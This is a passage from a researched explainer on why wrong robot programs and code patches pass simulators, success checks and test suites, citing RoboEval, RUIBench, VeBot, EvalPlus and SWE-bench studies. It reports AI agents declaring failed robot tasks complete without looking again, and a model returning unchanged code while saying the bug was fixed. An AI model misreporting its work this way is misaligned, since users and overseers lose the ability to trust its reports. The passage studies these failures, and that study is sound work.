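Hu and colleagues then trained four small open models on the filtered data and tested them on RoboEval, a benchmark of 16 robot tasks that runs each program in its own simulator and checks the robot's actions and their order. The models' pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes, rose by an average of 19.9 percentage points with this training and was 9.7 points higher than with plain Self-Instruct data.

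They also tried the parts of the method separately on one of the four models, a version of Codellama with 7 billion parameters. The table below gives pass@1 under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and at a temperature of 0.2, which adds a little randomness. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Training data | pass@1, greedy | pass@1, temperature 0.2 | Stopped with an error | Ran cleanly but failed the task |
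|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00% | 39.31% | 38.31% | 22.4% |
| Self-Instruct | 55.00% | 52.69% | 20.94% | 26.4% |
| Self-Instruct without unsolvable tasks | 60.00% | 57.62% | 23.38% | 19.0% |
| The same, with the simulator check | 63.75% | 63.88% | 14.13% | 22.0% |
| The same, with rewritten instructions instead | 58.75% | 59.81% | 23.44% | 16.8% |
| Both (Robo-Instruct) | 68.75% | 66.00% | 17.07% | 16.9% |

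"Unsolvable" here means that none of the programs Llama 3 wrote for a task ran successfully.

To calculate the last column, we need the pass@1 scores from the same runs as the error rates. The greedy scores are all multiples of 1.25 points, or 1/80, while the scores at temperature 0.2 vary in steps of about 1/1,600. Error rates such as 20.94% fit only the finer steps, so they almost certainly come from the runs at temperature 0.2. We subtract the pass rate and the error rate from 100% to get the share of programs that ran to the end but didn't do the task. This assumes that no program both stopped with an error and passed.

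With the full method, 16.9% of all programs ran without an error but were wrong. Since 82.9% ran without an error, about one in five error-free programs was wrong, compared with more than one in three for the untrained model. These programs only had to run in RoboEval's simulator without an error, so the figures do not measure how many wrong programs passed Robo-Instruct's own filter. They do show how often a robot program can be wrong without breaking any of the simulator's rules.

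Training on data that had passed the simulator check cut the share of programs that stopped with an error from 23.4% to 14.1%. The share that ran without an error but failed the task rose slightly, from 19.0% to 22.0%. Rewriting the instructions had almost no effect on the first share and slightly reduced the second. One would expect this if the model learned to avoid impossible actions from the simulator check and to follow instructions from the rewriting. But a difference of two or three points on 16 tasks could easily be due to chance.

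### Rewriting the request to fit the program

A program can pass the simulator and still not follow its instruction. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the instruction includes checking for an apple, but the program never checks. They fix such mismatches by keeping the program and changing the instruction.

A language model receives the instruction and the program and explains what each robot function does in that program. It then describes the program step by step and writes a new instruction from the description. Finally, it compares the new instruction with the original and keeps the one that fits the program better.

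Changing the instruction to match the program is reasonable for training data, because an example is useful when the two agree. No user needs the original instruction carried out, so either could be changed. Keeping the program is safer, because a changed program would have to be run in the simulator again.

Editing the request to match the program would be backwards for a person who wants something done. A user who asks a robot to check for an apple has a reason for asking, and doesn't benefit if the software drops the check from both the program and the request. The edited request could still be useful if the user saw it before the robot moved, because they could notice that the check was missing and object.

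Rewriting the instruction doesn't solve this problem either. The model might change "tidy the courtyard" to "if there is a building here, pick it up". The program would then match its instruction exactly, but the robot still couldn't pick up a building.

### Would a weight limit fix it?

Developers could give the simulator facts about what the robot can lift, but these depend on the object as well as the robot, and a program may name any object. Limits that depend only on the robot are easier to supply, because its developer can look them up. Robo-Instruct lets developers add physical limits to the simulator. Hu and colleagues describe a gripper that can turn only between −30° and +30°. A program that turns it by 30° three times in the same direction must fail, whatever angle the gripper starts from, and the simulator detects this.

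One way to repair the simulator is to list the objects the robot can lift and forbid everything else. Another is to use a table of typical object weights and a weight limit. Suppose the robot can lift 2 kg, and the list and the table each contain a few hundred common household objects. Suppose also that a developer has added buildings to the table, but not watering cans.

| What the program picks up | Can the robot lift it? | List of liftable objects | Weight limit |
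|---|---|---|---|
| A building | No | Rejects it, rightly | Rejects it, rightly |
| An empty watering can | Yes | Rejects it, wrongly | Has no weight for it |
| A box full of books | No | Accepts it, wrongly, because boxes are on the list | Accepts it, wrongly, because a typical box is light |
| A light switch on the wall | No | Rejects it, rightly | Accepts it, wrongly, because it weighs very little |
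| An architect's cardboard model that the program calls "building" | Yes | Rejects it, wrongly | Rejects it, wrongly |

The list of permitted objects brings back the fixed world that Robo-Instruct was meant to avoid, so the simulator again rejects good programs about watering cans. The weight limit is less strict, but the developer has to decide what happens when an object has no recorded weight. If the simulator accepts such objects, a program can still pick up an "office block". If it rejects them, the weight table becomes another list of permitted objects.

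A bigger table would reduce both kinds of mistake. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues) offers a library of 130,000 objects for robot simulation, with text descriptions, scale and mass. That is over a hundred times the number of different objects in the 5,000 Self-Instruct programs, so it might cover most of what a household robot encounters. The simulator would still have to match each name in a program to the right entry, but a "box" could be full or empty, and the building in `pick("building")` could be made of cardboard.

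A simulator could combine the two approaches, using recorded facts for familiar objects and inventing facts about the rest. It would then reject the table and the building and still let the robot look for a watering can. It would make most of its mistakes on unfamiliar objects, where the developer would still have to choose between accepting impossible programs and rejecting good ones.

The simulator also accepts impossible actions other than lifting. Under the published rules, `go_to("Mars")` succeeds because Mars becomes a location when the program names it, and a program that asks a lamp whether it is ready to leave gets an answer. Hu and colleagues also apply their method to a digital assistant that puts events in a calendar. In their example, the user has a free morning and wants two separate hours for meeting students. The check rejects a program that books them at 9:30 and 10:00, because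 they overlap, but it would accept one that books them at 3:00 and 4:00 in the morning, because they don't.

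## Which wrong robot programs survive simulators and success checks?

Robo-Instruct's simulator rejects a program only when a run breaks one of the simulator's rules. Developers can also check what the robot did, such as whether it visited the right rooms in the right order, or whether the box it carried ended up on the pallet. These success checks reject many programs that run without an error. A wrong program that still passes has a mistake the check doesn't cover, which may involve part of the task, part of the physics, or a fact about the place where the robot will work.

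### Programs that run but do the wrong thing

In 2022, researchers used language models to plan household chores and measured separately whether the plans could run in a simulated home and whether people judged them correct. Converting each step into a similar action that the simulator allowed made many more plans executable, but the researchers found a trade-off between executability and correctness. Conversion can turn a sensible plan that won't run into one that runs but does something else.

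*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboEval, a 16-task benchmark later used to test the models trained on Robo-Instruct's data. In one example, a robot has to count the conference rooms that have no markers. If a test checks only the number the robot announces, a program that always says "two" passes whenever two rooms have none. RoboEval therefore checks the trace, which is the ordered list of robot functions the program called, with their arguments. The trace has to show the robot going to every conference room and looking for markers before it answers.

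Each task comes with several simulated worlds, which differ in their rooms, objects, people, and how those people reply. RoboEval runs the program in each world and tests the resulting trace against a condition for that world. The conditions use temporal logic, which can express that something happens eventually, always, or only after something else.

In another example from Hu and colleagues, a user wants to have lunch with Alice. The robot has to ask her in her office and, if she agrees, tell her to meet the user in the lobby. In one world Alice will say yes, and in another she will say no. The conditions are:

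- If Alice says yes, the robot goes to the office, later asks about lunch, and later still tells her to meet in the lobby.
- If Alice says no, the robot goes to the office and later asks about lunch, but never tells her to meet after that.

A program that invites Alice regardless of her answer fails in the second world, and one that invites her before asking fails in the first. Neither program would produce an error, so a simulator that checks only for errors would accept both.

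These two conditions don't mention where the robot is when it delivers the invitation. A program can satisfy both by asking Alice in her office, then driving to the kitchen and saying to meet in the lobby when no one is there. Other tasks in the benchmark check where the robot speaks, and many programs failed those checks. Failing to speak in the right place and taking the wrong first or last action together accounted for 67% to 100% of task errors in the five models Hu and colleagues tested.

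Most of these errors came from requests to "come back and tell me". The programs often didn't record where the robot had started, so they couldn't send it back there. Some sent it to a place the model guessed from the context, such as a kitchen that the request never mentioned. Even a correct count is useless to a user in the lobby if the robot announces it in an empty conference room. Tasks that named the destination, as in "return to the mail room", didn't have this problem.

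In four tasks that needed everyday knowledge, such as knowing that beef jerky is savoury, Hu and colleagues kept only the conditions about that knowledge. The models mostly scored higher with fewer conditions to meet.

The main drawback of RoboEval's method is that somebody has to write the conditions for each task by hand. That is practical for 16 benchmark tasks, but a user with a new request will rarely write temporal logic to go with it. For such requests, Hu and colleagues tried a filter that needs no task conditions, a forerunner of Robo-Instruct's. It runs each program five times in randomly chosen worlds and requests a new program if any run produces an error. All five models scored higher with the filter, and higher still with more retries. But a program that reports to the wrong room can pass every time, because that mistake doesn't produce an error.

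### A box that stays on the suction cup

Programs for factory robots need checks on what happens to the object as well as on what the robot does. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots, and the system ran them in RobotStudio, ABB's simulation software. In one task, an arm with a suction cup had to lift boxes from a conveyor and place them on a pallet.

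A generated program used the same release height setting for green boxes, which are 200 mm tall, as for orange boxes, which are 100 mm tall. The setting put the tool 40 mm above the top of an orange box but 60 mm below the top of a green one. The program compiled, the arm could reach every target, and the command to switch off the suction ran, but the green box stayed on the cup. Raising the setting from 40 mm to 140 mm fixed the problem.

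Zhou and colleagues caught the failure because their check tracked the box's position. After the suction went off, the system accepted the placement only if the box no longer moved with the tool and stayed near its expected place on the pallet. A check of only the arm's position and the suction signal would have accepted the program. The checks of the program's text alone also missed the mistake, because the release height is wrong only relative to the size of the box.

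A second task, stacking 14 green boxes in a pyramid, shows why the length of a test matters. The first two attempts failed because some targets were out of the robot's reach. The third placed six boxes correctly before the controller reported that a wrist joint had gone out of range. A test that ended after the sixth box would have accepted that program. The fix was to bring the wrist back to a neutral position each time the robot returned home.

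### Stopping without standing still

Developers rarely know which wrong programs their success check accepts. In *ROBODX*, Dan (2026) set out to measure this for a check on repairs to robot software. The robot, a simulated vehicle with two driven wheels, had to follow a route. Dan took correct navigation software, added one or more known faults, and asked an AI agent to repair it.

A verifier that the agent never sees then checks the repair. It runs tests of individual functions, 21 simulated missions, and a comparison to confirm that when the whole world shifts and rotates, the robot's path does too. The function tests alone would be far too weak, since on 94 of Dan's tasks they accepted the unrepaired software 35 times.

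Dan tested the verifier for false rejections and false acceptances. Dan applied the correct repair to each of 296 tasks and checked each repair twice, and the verifier accepted it all 592 times. It did so only after Dan had replaced a hidden test that rejected a correct repair. Dan also applied five kinds of wrong repair to every task, and the verifier rejected all 1,480.

All 1,480 wrong repairs left the original fault in the code, so they couldn't show whether the verifier would detect new damage to working software. Dan therefore made a harder test by adding misdirected or random edits to software that already had the correct repair. The verifier accepted 132 of these edits, and Dan inspected each one.

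| What the accepted edit did | Number of edits |
|---|---|
| Changed no file | 54 |
| Changed only code that the robot does not use | 64 |
| Changed the robot's behaviour, but within the stated requirements | 12 |
| Broke a stated requirement | 2 |

So 130 of the 132 acceptances were right. The verifier checked 186 such edits in all and rejected the other 54. If every rejected edit broke a requirement, then 56 edits did in total, and the verifier wrongly accepted two of them, or about 3.6%.

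Both of the missed edits made the robot turn on the spot after it reached its goal. The documentation required the robot to stop there, but the check that it had stopped read only its forward speed. With forward speed *v* in metres per second, the robot passed if

|*v*| ≤ 0.05.

A robot spinning in place has *v* = 0, so it passes however fast it turns. The verifier's check for an emergency stop, which applies after the robot loses its network connection, includes the turning rate ω in radians per second:

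√(*v*² + (0.1ω)²) ≤ 0.02.

A robot that turns at one radian per second gives 0.1 on the left and fails. The simulator already recorded the quantity that would have exposed both edits, but the goal check left it out.

An earlier set of tasks had a different gap. The verifier accepted an edit that disabled the code for turning the robot on the spot before it sets off. All the simulated missions started with the robot facing within a limited range of directions, so none of them needed that code.

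Some faults cause failures only when something else also goes wrong. One of Dan's examples has two faults. The first makes the robot steer back to its route a tenth as hard as it should, and the second removes a line of code that slows the robot while it turns. The robot fails six of the 21 missions with the weak steering alone and 16 with both faults. It fails none with the missing line alone, because a robot that steers properly finishes its turns quickly. An agent can therefore pass all 21 missions by fixing the steering, without restoring the missing line.

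Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, produced passing repairs for 49 of 50 tasks that each had two faults, but only 17 of those repairs removed both. Whether the other 32 programs are wrong depends on the specification. More than half of the leftover faults were settings whose correct values weren't in the documentation, so leaving them in place violated no stated requirement. On the tasks where the documentation gave the correct form of every such fault, five of the model's 19 passing repairs still left one in place.

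### When the robot's controller declares success

An AI agent that controls a robot step by step also has to decide when to stop, and people may treat its report that the task is complete as a check. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such reports are by giving two agents 30 tasks for robot arms, such as moving the rings in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and inserting a graphics card into a computer. A separate scorer judged each attempt from the recorded movements, and the agents did not see its verdicts.

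| | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the agent declared complete | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Failed attempts that the agent declared complete | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Declarations that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |

The second row is the false acceptance rate when the announcement is used as the check, and it is very high. The third row is lower only because most attempts succeeded.

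The agents often had the evidence they needed to detect their failures. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed the last camera images an agent had received to a model that had not taken part in the attempt. This model identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false declarations of success and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents made most of their false declarations without looking at the scene again.

The researchers also wrote automatic checks for two single actions, grasping an object and placing it. The checks used only measurements that a real robot would have, and they agreed with 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels. Agreement was 97.3% for grasps and 80.0% for placements, which corresponds to 72 of 74 grasps and 60 of 75 placements. It is easier to tell whether a gripper is holding something than whether an object is where it should be.

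The next experiment gave the agents the results of these checks, with 60 attempts for each set-up. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Set-up | Attempts that succeeded | Failed attempts declared complete | Number of false declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.3% | 87.5% | 14 of 16 |
| The check reports failed actions | 73.3% | 81.2% | 13 of 16 |
| The check reports them and the robot tries again | 66.7% | 75.0% | 15 of 20 |

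The agents declared a smaller share of their failures complete, but the number of these false declarations hardly changed. In the last row, the share fell because there were more failures. Checking single actions gave no clear benefit, and the groups are too small to conclude much more. A robot can pick up and place every domino as instructed and still leave them too far apart to knock each other over.

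A stricter approach is to set a separate test of success in advance. *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes a program for a robot arm, including the program's own tests of when each stage is finished. Before the program is written, the system derives a rule for success from the instruction. For "open the drawer", the rule requires the drawer to have moved a certain distance. The paper calls a run a "false completion" if the program reports success but the rule is not met.

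The system accepts a program if at least one trial run meets the rule and no trial run is a false completion. Without the first condition, it would accept a program that never declares success, since such a program has no false completions. It still accepts a program that opens the drawer in one run out of ten and declares nothing in the other nine. One good run is a reasonable start, because the system uses the successful runs to train a more dependable controller. A distance rule for the drawer would be satisfied even if the robot pulled the drawer open so hard that everything in it spilled.

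### Success that depends on a simulator's mistakes

A success check can measure the right thing and still accept a wrong program if the simulator gets the physics wrong. Simulators move objects forward in short time steps and estimate the forces where they touch. Suppose a robot flicks a ball 2 cm across at 5 metres a second towards a bin with walls 1 cm thick, and the simulator checks for contact only 100 times a second, once per step. The ball moves 5 cm between checks, so it can pass through a wall without the simulator detecting contact.

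The ball moves 5 cm per step. It overlaps the wall only while its centre is within a 3 cm stretch, so it can be on one side of the wall at one step and on the other side at the next. The simulated ball passes through the wall and lands in the bin, so the check accepts the program, but a real ball would bounce off. Taking 200 steps a second would prevent this error, since the ball would move only 2.5 cm per step, but a faster ball could still pass through.

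Developers who generate many programs and keep the ones that succeed will also keep any that succeed only because of such an error.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the simulator allowed physically impossible geometry. The suction cup's reference point ended up 60 mm inside a box, where a real suction cup couldn't go without breaking through the top. In a real factory, the same mistake would probably have crushed the box or stopped the arm. In RobotStudio, the fault showed up because the box failed to detach. If the simulated box had detached when the suction went off, the program would probably have passed.

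Simulation can differ greatly from reality even when no single error stands out. Bai and colleagues ran five of their tasks on a real robot arm, for 650 attempts in all, and a person judged each result. They compared agents that sent one action at a time with agents that wrote short programs of several actions.

| Agent and method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
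| Claude Code, one action at a time | 66.7% | 42.0% |
| Claude Code, programs | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| Codex, one action at a time | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Codex, programs | 73.3% | 56.0% |

With Claude Code, programs beat the other method by 23 percentage points in simulation but trailed it by six on the real robot. The simulated figures come from only 30 attempts each, compared with 150 on the real robot, but the programs' drop from 90% to 36% success is too large to be due to chance.

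The table shows how poorly success in simulation and success on the real robot predicted each other. It doesn't directly measure how many wrong programs a simulator accepts, because the agents started afresh on the real robot and didn't rerun programs that had passed in simulation. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference between simulated and real results to noisy depth measurements, small calibration errors and slipping grasps. The object positions measured by the robot's two cameras sometimes differed by as much as 1.5 cm. In one attempt, a program from Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and the agent then declared the task complete. In successful attempts, the agents often placed an object, looked at it and corrected its position.

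Behaviour learned in simulation can transfer to physical robots. Wang and colleagues trained controllers for nine tasks in simulation, then ran the camera-based versions for six of them on two makes of physical arm without further training. These controllers respond to new images as the arm moves, whereas an arm following a fixed list of positions repeats any error in the original measurements.

### Simulated places that nobody has shown to be workable

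The scene in which a program runs can also contain errors, especially now that AI agents build simulated scenes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) describes a system in which a person specifies a workplace and a task, and agents produce the objects, arrange them and write the rules for how the site operates. Automatic checks test the objects' geometry and interactions, and the agents revise whatever fails.

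A scene can pass these checks even if the job is impossible in it. For example, the objects might all have plausible shapes and weights, with no overlaps, but the only free shelf might be beyond the robot's reach. Every program would then fail, including good ones. A scene can also be too easy, which lets wrong programs pass. For example, a slot might be so wide that a badly aligned part still drops into it.

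The company tested how well its system produces objects and scenes, but its experiments don't show that the system can generate any of its seven benchmark workplaces from start to finish. The company also reports that generated success criteria are hard to keep faithful to the task, and it requires a person to confirm them.

One successful run is enough to show that a simulated task is possible. Bai and colleagues kept a layout only if a hand-written program, given the location of everything, could solve it in the simulator. A failed run doesn't prove that a layout is impossible, since a better program might succeed. A layout that passes could still be unworkable with real objects, because the result depends on the simulator's physics.

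A workable scene may also be unrealistic. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) separately score how well a generated scene matches the real world and whether the robot completed the task. To judge completion, they give eight frames of a video to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. This check is easy to apply to new tasks, which may not have a hand-written success function. But eight still images could easily fail to show whether a robot is standing at its goal or spinning there.

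Most simulated tests also start each attempt in a fresh scene, while a factory robot has to continue from wherever the previous job left things. *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out that a robot with a 95% chance of success at each job completes 20 in a row only about 36% of the time, if the jobs are independent. They may not be in practice, because a part the robot drops during one job can block the next. A program that ignores dropped parts could pass every test of a single job but stop working within an hour.

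### Checking against the room as it is now

Even an otherwise accurate simulator can be out of date if someone has moved a chair, shut a door or taken a cup away since the robot last mapped the house. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with VeBot, a system that checks a program in pieces while the robot carries it out.

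VeBot first has the language model write the program in a small language with commands such as `goto`, `grasp` and `say`. A compiler then checks spelling, grammar and a few rules about order, such as starting the mapping software before navigating. These checks don't depend on the room.

The next stage tests each command's preconditions against the latest map and the objects the robot has detected. A movement must not cause a collision. An object to be grasped must be within the arm's reach, and the gripper must be able to get into the required position. VeBot approves commands in order until it reaches one it can't decide whether to approve, and the robot then carries out the approved commands.

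Suppose the robot has to fetch a TV remote from a table in a part of the house it hasn't seen. VeBot can't check whether the robot can reach the table, so it sends the robot to the nearest point known to be reachable. The robot's sensors extend the map, and VeBot resumes checking. The program also contains the condition "if the remote is on the table", and VeBot can't choose a branch until the robot has looked. If the last command would send the robot to a spot that an obstacle now blocks, VeBot stops and returns an error message to the language model, which rewrites the rest of the program.

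Nie and colleagues tested VeBot on 35 household tasks in simulation with five language models. It reached a success rate of over 88% with every model, while three earlier methods stayed below 60%. They then ran 15 tasks on a real robot in a one-room household setting. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five models.

| Method | Successful tasks out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Python code, run without checks | 3 to 6 |
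| Python code, with error messages returned to the model | 5 to 7 |
| The same, with extra checks that the model writes itself | 5 to 8 |
| VeBot | 12 to 14 |

The gain is large, and it holds on a real robot with real sensors. However, Nie and colleagues count a task as successful if the program runs without program errors or runtime failures, even if the robot doesn't do what the user asked. Some tasks are vague requests such as "I am thirsty". A program that made the robot drive to the kitchen and say "hello" would count as a success if the robot hit nothing on the way. The figures therefore measure executability, and we can't tell from them how many of the successful programs did what the user asked.

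VeBot's preconditions cover reach and collisions but not weight, so VeBot could approve picking up a heavy office table if the robot had detected it and could get its gripper around the edge. The map can also go out of date. If someone steps into the robot's path just after VeBot approves a movement, the approval no longer holds. The researchers leave rechecking after unexpected changes to future work.

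Checking in pieces also has a drawback, since the robot has already acted by the time VeBot detects that a later command is impossible. This hardly matters if the robot is left holding a remote control, but it could matter a lot if the robot empties one freezer and then can't reach the other freezer.

An action can fail even when every precondition holds as it starts. VeBot can confirm that a cup is within reach before the robot closes its gripper, but the cup may slip as the arm lifts it. Detecting the slip requires a check after the grasp, like the one that agreed with people on 97.3% of grasps in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Finding out whether the user got the drink would require another check, on the whole task.

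## How often is code that passes its tests wrong?

Several groups have measured how much of the code that passes its tests is wrong. They collect programs that passed, apply a stricter standard than the original tests, and count the failures. The count depends a great deal on whether the standard is that the code behaves correctly, that it behaves the same as a reference solution, or that a project's maintainers would accept it, since they may reject code that works.

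The shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 or more, so a function that charges 5 for an order of exactly 50 is wrong. If the total is negative, the shop's own version returns 5. A function that stops with an error instead differs from this reference, but nobody has specified what should happen to a negative order. A function with a separate if-statement for every whole number up to 50 might return the right charge for each of those totals, but few maintainers would merge it.

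### Short functions

HumanEval, whose tests ChatGPT's faulty list function passed, is a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. In 2023 Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to test the same programs much more thoroughly. For each task, EvalPlus used ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs from the reference solution. It then produced about 1,000 more by repeatedly altering these in ways that suited their type, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The researchers also wrote preconditions for 83 of the tasks to screen out inputs the functions were never meant to handle. EvalPlus ran each program and the reference solution on the same inputs and counted any difference in their outputs as a failure.

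The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% (145 of 164 tasks) to 76.2% (125), and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% (120) to 63.4% (104). So about 14% of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests were wrong, as were about 13% of ChatGPT's. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, lost only 6% of its passing programs and moved ahead of ChatGPT.

The list function, which put its sorted results into a set, shows how a fault can stay hidden. In the usual version of Python, a small set of whole numbers comes out roughly in order of their remainders after division by eight. HumanEval's tests used numbers like 2, 3 and 4, which come out in the right order by luck. EvalPlus gave the function [6, 8, 1] as both inputs. The 8 has remainder zero, so it came out first and the function failed.

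Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing some brackets. None of HumanEval's own tests revealed the error. Correct programs would have failed if compared with that reference on many more inputs, so the researchers first rewrote and tested all the references.

A year earlier, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its system for programming contests, had estimated how often passing programs were wrong. Li, Choi and colleagues took 50 solved problems from each of several datasets and read one passing program for each problem. They judged 30% of the programs wrong for HumanEval and 60% for APPS, a larger collection of programming problems. In their own dataset, CodeContests, extra generated tests cut the rate from 62% to 4%. These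 rates count only programs that gave wrong answers, and including programs that were too slow would have raised the 4% to 46%.

The 30% figure for HumanEval is about twice what EvalPlus found for GPT-4 with the same original tests. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, since a sample of 50 gives a margin of about 13 points either way. The programs were also generated differently. The AlphaCode team used a small model with up to 200 attempts at each problem, and a weak model with many attempts has more chances to produce a wrong program that happens to pass.

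### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Professional programmers mostly change large existing programs. SWE-bench tests models on this kind of work with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests.

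OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests, all of which a patch must pass. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks. The 500 it kept, which had clear descriptions and fair tests, became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that if the first group of tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". That assumes the tests are sufficient, and researchers soon began checking whether they were.

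### Wrong, or only different?

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 patches that three coding agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, ignoring tests of formatting, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the human-written reference patch passed.

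They then looked for differences that no existing test covered. A language model wrote tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other, and the researchers ran each promising test 20 times on both versions to remove those with inconsistent results. On the remaining tests, 260 of the patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference.

This doesn't mean that 29.6% of the patches were wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four certainly right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the issue descriptions didn't specify the behaviour that differed.

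One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With a certain setting switched off, SymPy reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch stopped these false reports by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy also accepted points whose coordinates were imaginary. An undecided patch was for a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that caused a crash when users tried to save certain figures for later use. Both the patch and the reference stopped the crash, but only the reference gave the reloaded figure access to its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The issue didn't specify whether the reloaded figure should have that access.

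From these results, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, or about 97 of 877. The inspected sample implies about 74 wrong patches among the 260, and another 23 had failed the projects' own tests but were not flagged by the generated ones. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Patches that neither method flagged count as right in both figures, though they could also be wrong.

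Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, made a similar comparison with tests written by GPT-4o, and two of the researchers reviewed the differences by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had produced for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because it covers only tasks already found to have weak tests.

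UTBoost also found that the script SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log sometimes mistook a comment for the name of a test. Repairing the script revealed 79 roughly independent cases in SWE-bench Verified of wrong patches marked as passing. With both corrections, the leading agent at the time lost only seven of its 275 passes, or 2.5%.

In a much larger search, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified against stronger tests, again written with language models. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, a much higher share than in the smaller search. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place.

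Here a patch counts as wrong if it fails one of the new tests, so an overly strict new test would inflate the rate. In the researchers' main example, the web framework Django has to pass a database password as text to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text, but twenty-five patches don't, so they fail if the password is a number, a case the original tests didn't cover. This is an error only if Django users are allowed to set a numeric password, and the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords.

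People can disagree about whether a patch is wrong even when there is an apparent counterexample. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined passing patches in SWE-Gym, a similar set of tasks for training models, and used counterexamples to confirm which patches were wrong. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the patches confirmed as wrong, without knowing the verdict. One judged 10 of them wrong, and the other 12.

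### Suites with no test for the change

Every SWE-bench task includes at least one test that fails until someone fixes the issue. In many real projects, developers fix bugs without adding such a test, so passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the fix is correct.

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 212 small changes from the histories of eight open-source projects written mainly in C. For each change, the models received the affected file and the original description, and had one attempt at writing the new code. The researchers ran the project's test suite where they could. Two PhD students also independently inspected every result, comparing it with the human version and tracing what it would do with inputs that triggered the bug.

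The published tables let us calculate only a lower limit on the share of passing patches that were wrong. For example, in the seven projects with a test suite, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed but the students judged 60 of its patches correct, so at least 64 of the passing patches must have been wrong.

| Model | Patches that passed the suite | Patches judged correct in the seven projects | Passing patches that were wrong, at least |
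|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 60 | 64 (52%) |
| Ministral 3, 14 billion parameters | 84 | 30 | 54 (64%) |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | 77 | 43 | 34 (44%) |

FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, had the most striking results. The researchers could run the test suite on 56 of GPT-4o's 75 patches, and all 56 passed. The students judged only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the patches that passed were wrong.

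One reason wrong code passes is that the suite may have no test for the bug, in which case even a patch that does nothing will pass. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged for 15 of the 212 tasks, and at least one of those responses included a statement that the problem was fixed. In other cases, GPT-4o fixed a fault in one place and left the same fault in another.

These rates are high partly because the models are weak by current standards and couldn't run their code or try again. But a better model wouldn't make the test suites stronger. If a suite has no test for the requested change, passing it is some evidence that other things still work, but no evidence that the change does.

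### Working code that maintainers would not merge

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI patches' acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

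Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. METR got much the same result with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as good enough if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke something else, but rejected others for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing code was wrong. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly on tasks where the older model's patches had failed the tests and the newer model's patches had poor code quality as their only fault. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of these problems. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

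### Correct patches that fail

A study of passing patches can't show how many correct patches the tests rejected. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

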